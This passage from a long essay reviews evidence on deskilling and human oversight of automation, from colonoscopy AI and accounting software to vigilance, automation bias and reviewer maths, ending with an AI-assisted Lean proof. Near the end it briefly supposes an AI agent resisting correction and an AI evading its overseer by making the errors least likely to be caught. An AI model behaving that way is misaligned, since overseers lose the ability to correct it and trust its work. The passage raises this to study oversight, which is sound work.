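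The study can't show which of these readings is correct. It had no comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI that winter, where a change in patients would also have lowered detection rates. In their reply to published letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

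Yuichi Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps include adenomas and other growths, and doctors can count them without waiting for laboratory results.

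| Doctors | Growths counted | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | Adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | Polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The gap between the two studies' odds ratios could be due to chance.

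If the difference is real, timing may explain it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps even while they were using it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

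A Japanese study counts against the idea that alternating between AI and no AI causes a loss of skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, reported on a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 examinations over three years, the detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of examinations before the centre installed AI.

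Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial on the result, also notes that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese study found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate for cancers was more than twice as high. The letter proposes that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. It seems at least as likely that the patients differed, because invasive cancers are harder to overlook than small adenomas and the study did not assign patients to rooms at random. If they did differ, the steady detection rate without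 AI is also less reassuring.

### Accountants without their software

The best-documented case of lost ability comes from an accounting office whose software followed fixed rules and used no modern AI. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) held 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at a northern European company with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants used the software from 2008 until 2015. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), the first report of the case, gave the period as more than a decade. News articles still repeat that figure, but the 2023 paper is more detailed and puts the period at seven years.

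The program managed clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. Accountants write off part of an asset's value each year, but a company's accounts and its tax return can follow different rules. Suppose a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's value in its accounts and €25,000 on its tax return. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years, and do the same for every other asset the company owns. Mistakes can build up for years and are then hard to trace.

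The program did all this and produced a report that looked just like the official tax form. An accountant called Sue (all names are pseudonyms) had worked at the company for years before it introduced the program. She said that with the program "you didn't have to think about anything at all".

In 2015, managers chose a single system for all the company's accounting, but it had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns. One accountant explained that the staff had not known the old program did this, or that anyone needed to. The company had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to find and correct the errors.

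The accountants relearned the task by working backwards from old files, studying tax law and solving practice cases in workshops. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

All this evidence comes from interviews. Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after they used the program, and their memories of what they once knew may be inaccurate. Some accountants had joined at about the time the program arrived and never learned the harder parts of the task, so the case combines deskilling with never-skilling. But Sue had experience from before the program, and she too became unsure how to do the work.

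The software may have been worth having anyway. In a later article, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial and thought his team had become complacent without noticing. The researchers did not weigh the time the software saved over seven years against the errors and the retraining.

### How reliance, complacency and skill loss reinforce each other

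Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a set of feedback loops. An accountant who does a tedious task attentively is slow at first but builds skill, so the task gets easier over time. Leaving the task to the program makes it easier immediately.

Because the program almost never failed, the accountants came to assume everything was in order, an attitude the researchers call complacency. They stopped checking the reports, keeping up with tax law, and following what the program did. They forgot some of what they had known and didn't learn the new rules when the law changed. The task became harder to do by hand, which gave them even more reason to rely on the program.

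A second feedback loop involved the company's managers. Because the program saved time and caused no visible problems, they saw no need to insist on training. They had sent one accountant on outside courses to learn the rules and teach the others, but nobody checked what the others had learned, and one of them recalled not paying attention. The trained accountant left the company soon after hearing that the program would be discontinued.

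The program could also show how it had arrived at its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have made the accountants rely on the program more, because they knew an explanation was there if they needed it. Unger and Narayanan propose AI systems that show their sources and intermediate steps. These displays could have the same weakness, since they help people stay capable only if people read them.

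The researchers worked out these loops from this one case, using a standard template from management theory, and then asked professional accountants whether the result made sense. The account is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A company could test one part of it by requiring randomly chosen offices to do a few cases by hand each month, then comparing skills across all its offices after a year or two. The colonoscopy results suggest that the loops are not inevitable, since doctors in Japan worked with AI for three years without any visible decline in skill.

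### Three things called deskilling

Researchers and journalists use the word "deskilling" for at least three changes. People may lose the ability to do a task, so that they do it badly even when they try hard. They may keep the ability but make less effort when the tool is absent. Or they may sensibly neglect a skill they no longer need, so they lose ability but nobody is worse off. Detecting each change would take a different measurement.

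| Change | What would show it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of ability | People do worse than before without the tool, even with plenty of time and a strong reason to do well | The accountants |
| Less effort | People spend less time or attention when the tool is off, and recover as soon as they have a reason to try | Experiments on doctors' attention |
| Rational neglect | Final results are no worse among people without the skill, even counting the times when the tool fails | A surgeon's recollections |

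The accountants come closest to passing the first test. Clients and the tax agency were pressing them for correct figures, but they still needed many months of study. If they had merely been lazy, they should have fixed the problem much sooner under that pressure.

For the Polish doctors, reduced effort is a more plausible explanation than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They also argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to have changed much in skill over a few months. They use this argument to rule out changes unrelated to AI, but it applies equally to skill loss caused by AI.

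The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been the simplest sign of reduced effort. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help from a computer. In another experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen during a colonoscopy when the AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in one of the published letters, infer that doctors look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. But neither experiment measured how hard doctors try without AI after months of using it. The Norwegian trial came closer to separating effort from ability, because in its last phase the doctors could no longer expect help. It also recorded inspection times, but only for examinations in which the doctor took no samples and removed no polyps.

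In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. A doctor with AI might spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on bringing every fold of the bowel into view. The Polish study did not measure whether this happened, and any reallocation that did occur failed to raise the detection rate above its old level. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation is dangerous if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need without AI. They recommend that hospitals track results with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

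Rational neglect is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing how often people will need the old skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer methods can also deal with many of the complications. He gives no figures. On his account, neglecting the older skill became safe only when technology could handle emergencies as well as routine operations, because some patients still needed that skill until then.

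As a rough rule, keeping up a skill is worthwhile if practice costs less than p × L a year, where p is the chance of needing the skill in a given year and L is the extra loss from being without it then. If an accounting firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its software, and would then lose €500,000 more if its staff could not do the work by hand, it should be willing to spend up to €10,000 a year on practice. L is smaller if people can relearn the skill in time, which is more likely for an accountant who may have months to do so than for a pilot who has seconds after the autopilot disconnects.

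The accountants' neglect of their skills looked rational while the program was running. But managers decided how long it would run, and they had not realised how much the staff depended on it.

### How a profession loses a skill

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything, because retiring experts may not all be replaced. Suppose a profession has 900 experts with 30-year careers, so that 30 retire each year and 30 juniors take their places. If employers start giving the juniors' routine work to machines and only 15 juniors a year become experts, the number of experts will fall to 750 after ten years and 450 after 30, but tests of those who remain would never show a decline.

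This happened on a small scale at the accounting company. Expertise in fixed assets became concentrated in one person, newer staff never fully acquired it, and then that person left. The surgical trainees Beane studied also got much less practice when robots let senior surgeons operate with less help. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on expertise in medicine, describes a common worry that trainees will miss the repetition and correction that consolidate doctors' skills.

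Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that "deskilling" is also an established term for managers redesigning a job so that cheaper and less skilled workers can do it. The existing workers may lose none of their abilities, but the new job no longer teaches those abilities to the people who take it next.

The evidence on junior doctors in endoscopy is fairly reassuring so far. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few people, differences in talent could explain that. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did no worse after losing the AI than before they had it. But they had gained more than a year's practice in between, and nobody knows how much they would have improved without AI.

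In both of these studies, the trainees still did every examination themselves while the AI pointed out growths. The threat to junior work is greater when a machine does the whole task and nobody gives it to a junior. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Rinta-Kahila expects this to happen in programming, accounting and law. He thinks the next generation of programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, software engineers learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant. This supports one step of the argument behind his forecast, but the trial covered a single short session. To measure the effect on a profession, researchers would have to give the same unaided test to people who entered it before and after the change, at the same stage of their careers.

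In a 2026 survey cited by Lenharo, 70 per cent of American nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Endoscopists who already use AI seem less worried. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that, in hospitals for American military veterans, only a quarter of 124 endoscopists worried about relying on the tool too much, and nearly 78 per cent liked using it.

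Neither figure is strong evidence of how much skill anyone has lost, because people can worry about a loss that never happens or fail to notice one that does. One of the accountants told the researchers that, while the program was running, she had had "no worries whatsoever" about depending on it.

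## Noticing when the machine is wrong

People can have the skill to correct a machine but fail to use that skill because they don't notice the machine is wrong. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have found their true position in minutes, but for more than a day they did not know that the GPS position was wrong. Psychologists have studied failures like this since the Second World War and have found that people are bad at watching for faults that rarely occur.

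### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, gives the best-known explanation. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone who can.

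Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting and correcting instead of making a few well-timed adjustments. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency allows no such preparation. Emergencies also tend to involve something unusual, so they demand more skill than ordinary work.

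Former manual operators ran the early automated plants, which hid part of this problem. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

She cited evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

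Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking people to check a computer's decisions. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so the operator can't repeat its reasoning in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has "an impossible task".

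A later review of case studies, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. The point about checking decisions is weaker, though, when nobody has to check the work in real time. Bainbridge herself wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, and checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone reviewing a report or a computer program can take all afternoon, but the extra time helps only if they keep looking for errors.

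### Long watches and rare errors

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known experiment, people watched a clock hand that moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

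Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one when unsure, or stop looking.

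People miss more targets when the targets are rare, even in short sessions. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that appeared in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of images. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when they were common and 30 per cent when they were rare. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect. Someone reviewing the work of a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time is in a similar position to the people searching for the rare target.

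Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for two uncommon shapes among similar ones. Without help, the students missed 32 per cent of the targets. They never looked at a little over half of the targets they missed, and looked straight at the rest without recognising them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and concluded that drifting attention was the main reason for such misses. This fits the simulator study in which airline pilots whose minds wandered made more navigation errors.

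### Complacency towards reliable machines

People also watch a machine less closely once they have learned to trust it, particularly if they have other things to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the participants were supposed to catch it. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. Participants whose only task was to monitor the system caught nearly all of them.

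Parasuraman later reviewed the research with Dietrich Manzey in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with monitoring for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. It is also sensible to some extent, because a busy person should spend less time checking a machine that seldom fails. The mistake is to check so little that they wouldn't notice a change in the machine.

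Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. Unlike complacency, which concerns how closely people monitor the machine, it can affect even people who are checking carefully.

### Radiologists with deliberately wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects people from this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The table combines the study's results with group details reported by Diagnostic Imaging.

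| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the very experienced readers misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right for 28 of 40 mammograms, so by the synergy condition readers could improve on them only if they corrected wrong suggestions at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they spoiled right ones. The ratio was about 2.6 for the very experienced readers, while the inexperienced readers corrected and spoiled suggestions at almost the same rate. If the rates in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, the very experienced readers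 got about 71 per cent right and the inexperienced readers about 62 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for someone who copied every suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and was wrong unusually often. Readers might do better or worse with a real system. They would have had time to learn its weaknesses, but its errors would be rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

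Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the walls of blood vessels, on brain scans. Some scans contained a harmless feature that an AI system had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both with and without it. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, but the difference between the studies could be real. A mark shows exactly where on the scan to look, so an expert can check it more easily than an overall rating.

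### Consultants, annotators and trainee doctors

Language models produce whole arguments and plans, which are harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. About half worked on 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12 per cent more of the tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better results.

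The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. A spreadsheet of sales figures looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI solved the problem, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it. A short training session on using the model did not help. About 60 per cent of those who received it were right, compared with 70 per cent of those who had the model but no training.

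Most of these consultants could evidently have solved the problem unaided, so the model led some of them away from the right answer. Graders also tended to rate the AI users' written recommendations higher, whether or not the answer was right, so a reader who judged the reasoning by its presentation would have had little chance of noticing the error. The experiment used a single problem, chosen so that the model would get it wrong, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary consulting.

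Later studies suggest that people sometimes leave errors in place for reasons other than failing to see them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

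In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. They paired a wrong category with the right plan in only 4.3 per cent of evaluations. A hospital that tested only whether its doctors could recognise abnormalities would have missed the trainees' failure to act on what they had correctly seen.

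People who learned to program with an AI assistant may also lack the skill to find errors in AI-written code, as Shen and Tamkin's trial suggested.

### Why better machines can be harder to check

As a machine improves, its errors become rarer and people trust it more, so they may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each answer looks. Wrong answers look worse on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. The reviewer's criterion is how wrong an answer must look before they object to it.

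For a machine with accuracy a, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object only when the impression is more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. This is the same ratio as in the synergy condition. If β is the ratio and the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the share of errors the reviewer catches is

Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′),

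where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses a sensitivity of 2. A reviewer this good would judge 84 per cent of answers correctly if half of them were wrong. For the last column, β is 100 times smaller, because the reviewer considers a missed error 100 times as bad as a needless objection.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 10,000 answers | Share caught if all mistakes count equally | Errors missed | Share caught if a missed error is 100 times as bad |
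|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 46% | About 540 | 99% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% | About 90 | 84% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.7% | About 10 | 44% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. The share of errors caught falls only because it makes sense to object less often to a more accurate machine. Reviewers who worry more about missed errors catch far more of them but also raise more false alarms. With the machine that is 99 per cent accurate, they would object to about 16 per cent of its correct answers.

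People still miss fewer errors as the machine improves, so a better machine does less harm if they keep using it for the same work. But people tend to give more important work to machines they trust. In the example, raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent reduces the number of missed errors to about a sixth. If the average missed error then does more than six times as much harm as before, total harm increases.

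The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because a better machine probably eliminates its most obvious mistakes first. Students noticed the rigged calculator's errors more often when its answers were wildly wrong. If sensitivity fell from 2 to 1 as the machine reached 99.9 per cent accuracy, even the reviewer in the last column would catch only about 4 per cent of the errors.

Real people probably adjust less than this ideal reviewer. Participants in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment still found 70 per cent of the targets when only 1 per cent of the images contained one. To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers as they checked several generations of an AI system.

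### Deciding first, explanations and accountability

One simple remedy is for people to decide on their own answer before they see the machine's. The doctors in the kidney disease trial did this, and bad advice rarely misled them, but they also rejected much of the good advice. Deciding first therefore seems best suited to work where following a bad suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a good one. It also helps little if the person could not do the task alone.

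In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including having them make their own decision first. These reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chose software by customer satisfaction would probably reject them.

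Explanations have been a disappointing way to expose an AI's bad reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Displays of the AI's confidence have done slightly better. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the displays helped people trust the AI more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. People can gain from such a display only if they know something useful about the cases where the AI is unsure, and it can't help with errors the AI makes confidently.

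Whether accountability helps depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that participants in a simulated flight task showed less automation bias when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for other things, such as their response time, did not reduce the bias. General encouragement seems to be less effective, since Mackworth's urging had no effect and the chance of a gift card did not help students spot the rigged calculator's errors.

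### Second readers and seeded errors

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss only 9 per cent. But reviewers often miss the same errors. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which a pair of searchers missed no fewer rare targets than the better of the two did alone. Becker and colleagues mention a later study in which a second reader did reduce the effect of rarity on misses, so the evidence is mixed. Second readers should help most if they use different information or methods, because then they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

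Researchers have tried to make people search more thoroughly by forcing them to wait before answering, showing them half of the image at a time, and using eye tracking to tell them which parts they had not yet looked at. None of these removed the effect of rarity. The effect did disappear when people were told to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. But this produces a suspect in every image, and the effect came back when researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the suspect was a real target.

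Adding known targets has worked better. Many countries require airports to use a system that occasionally projects a fake gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was fake. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and the only one that worked was adding short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they mainly made people more willing to report a target. In two later studies of cervical cancer screeners and airport staff, similar bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless items.

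Becker and colleagues spread the known targets through the task. In their eye-tracking experiment, this raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no clear increase in false alarms. The students looked sooner at items resembling the targets that the researchers had added most often, but they did not look at more items per image. In another experiment, with 160 students and two kinds of target, students did not get better at finding a kind that the researchers never added.

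Chen and Howe compared this method with a second reader, keeping the total workload about the same. Volunteers looked for simulated tumours that appeared in 4 per cent of images. In one condition, two people viewed each image. In the other, one person viewed each image, along with enough extra images of known tumours that 44 per cent of all the images they saw contained one. The extra images increased both correct detections and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same in the two conditions. Chen and Howe therefore did not recommend a clinical trial. The volunteers were not radiologists, but the result suggests that seeded errors work about as well as a second reader.

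Bainbridge had rejected one version of this idea because she thought that making a computer fail more often on purpose would destroy the operator's trust. She cited a study in which a computer aid made results worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Planting errors in AI-written reports or code might not destroy trust if reviewers were told immediately afterwards which errors were planted, as airport screeners are. An employer could also use planted errors to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. But someone has to think of an error before planting it, and the experiment with two kinds of target suggests that practice on familiar errors does little to help people find unfamiliar ones.

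## Whether oversight requires keeping pace

Planted errors and second readers help people check a machine's answers one at a time. Some other forms of oversight require much less of the overseer. Writing out the argument that oversight requires people to keep pace with machines helps show how far that is true.

### The argument in premises

1. People who use AI tools will get more done as the tools improve.
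2. They will improve enough to match AI systems that work without them.
3. Anyone who can match an AI system at a task can recognise when the system has done it badly.
4. People will look carefully enough to notice.
5. Once they notice, they will be able to correct or stop the system in time.
6. Therefore people can oversee AI systems, however capable the systems become.

| Premise | Historical cases that bear on it | What happened |
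|---|---|---|
| 1. People with tools improve | Support agents, doctors, consultants | They usually did |
| 2. They match the machine alone | Chess, diagnosis, medical images | They usually fell short once the machine had a clear lead |
| 3. Matching skill reveals errors | Consultants, radiologists | Skill helped, but many people accepted errors they could have avoided alone |
| 4. People notice | The Royal Majesty, rigged calculators, searches for rare targets | They often failed to |
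| 5. They can act in time | Pilots | It depended on practice and on the time available |

The history provides the least evidence about premise 5, because an AI agent with goals of its own might act to keep its user from correcting it, which no calculator or autopilot ever did.

The second premise is the weakest, and the argument fails without it. But the conclusion could still be true, because an overseer may not need to match the machine's ability. A patient needs no surgical skill to point out that the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee, but usually can't tell whether the surgeon is using the right technique. An overseer with less skill than the machine can therefore catch some faults more easily than others.

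### When a poor checker is worth having

The synergy condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. Let M be the cost of an error that nobody catches, and F the cost of a false alarm, in which the person blocks or spoils a right answer. With a, r and s as before, checking pays if

(1 − a)rM > asF.

Rearranged, r/s has to exceed a/(1 − a) multiplied by F/M.

Suppose an AI system pays a company's suppliers and gets 99 per cent of 10,000 payments right. An employee checks each payment before it goes out and stops 50 of the 100 wrong ones, but also stops 198 (2 per cent) of the right ones. If each needless delay counts as a mistake, accuracy falls from 99 to 97.5 per cent. But if a wrong payment costs €10,000 and a needless delay costs €100, the employee saves €500,000 and causes delays costing €19,800. Even if each check costs €5 in wages, the company gains about €430,000. Leaving wages aside,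 checking is worthwhile whenever a wrong payment costs more than about four times as much as a delay.

An overseer can therefore be much worse than the machine and still be worth having. But four out of five of the employee's objections are mistaken, and a manager who looked only at those might abolish the check.

The example also assumes that the employee catches large errors as often as small ones. If one of the wrong payments is large enough to bankrupt the company, and the invoice behind it is a good forgery, catching half of the others won't save the company. Oversight should therefore be measured by the share of the harm it prevents. An AI system trying to evade its overseer would choose the kind of error the overseer catches least often, so a catch rate measured on accidental errors would overstate how often the overseer catches deliberate ones.

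### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. In July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, and others had verified it by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). The conjecture is that if a formula built from polynomials passes a certain test, another polynomial formula will reverse it. To check the counterexample, a sceptic needs only routine algebra to apply the test and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.

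Claims that nothing is wrong are usually harder to check than claims that something is. One failure is enough to show that a program is faulty, but to show that it is safe, a reviewer has to rule out every failure. Similarly, to confirm that a chess move wins, a player has to consider the replies to it, and the replies to those. In computer science, NP is the class of problems for which a short piece of evidence lets someone confirm a "yes" answer quickly. Deciding who wins at chess, on boards of any size, is almost certainly not in NP.

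So it matters less how clever the machine is than whether it can supply evidence that a limited overseer is able to check.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of whether oversight requires keeping pace, because its proof is far too long for anyone to read. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI.

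Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to the corresponding situation in the real problem. But he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An older proof of a related theorem depends on a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, and Claude proposed imitating it with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. We can't tell from his account how far Claude would have got without him.

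Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 175,187 files of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead of publishing a paper. The files contain about 17 million lines and no comments. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge has written that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

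Lean relies on a small program called the kernel. It goes through a proof step by step and accepts a step only if one of a few fixed rules of logic allows it. This check requires no insight into the subject of the proof, such as prime numbers. If a correct kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

People still have work to do. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, set out the questions to ask about AI-written proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, answers them for Alpöge's proof.

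| What had to be true | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| Lean's version of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement, and not one that merely resembles it | Two independent tools compared the statements |
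| Every step is valid | Lean's kernel and several other checkers examined the exported proof |

A day after the release, the two communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

Only the statement needed a mathematician's judgment, and it is easy to get a statement wrong. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. Someone might write it in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

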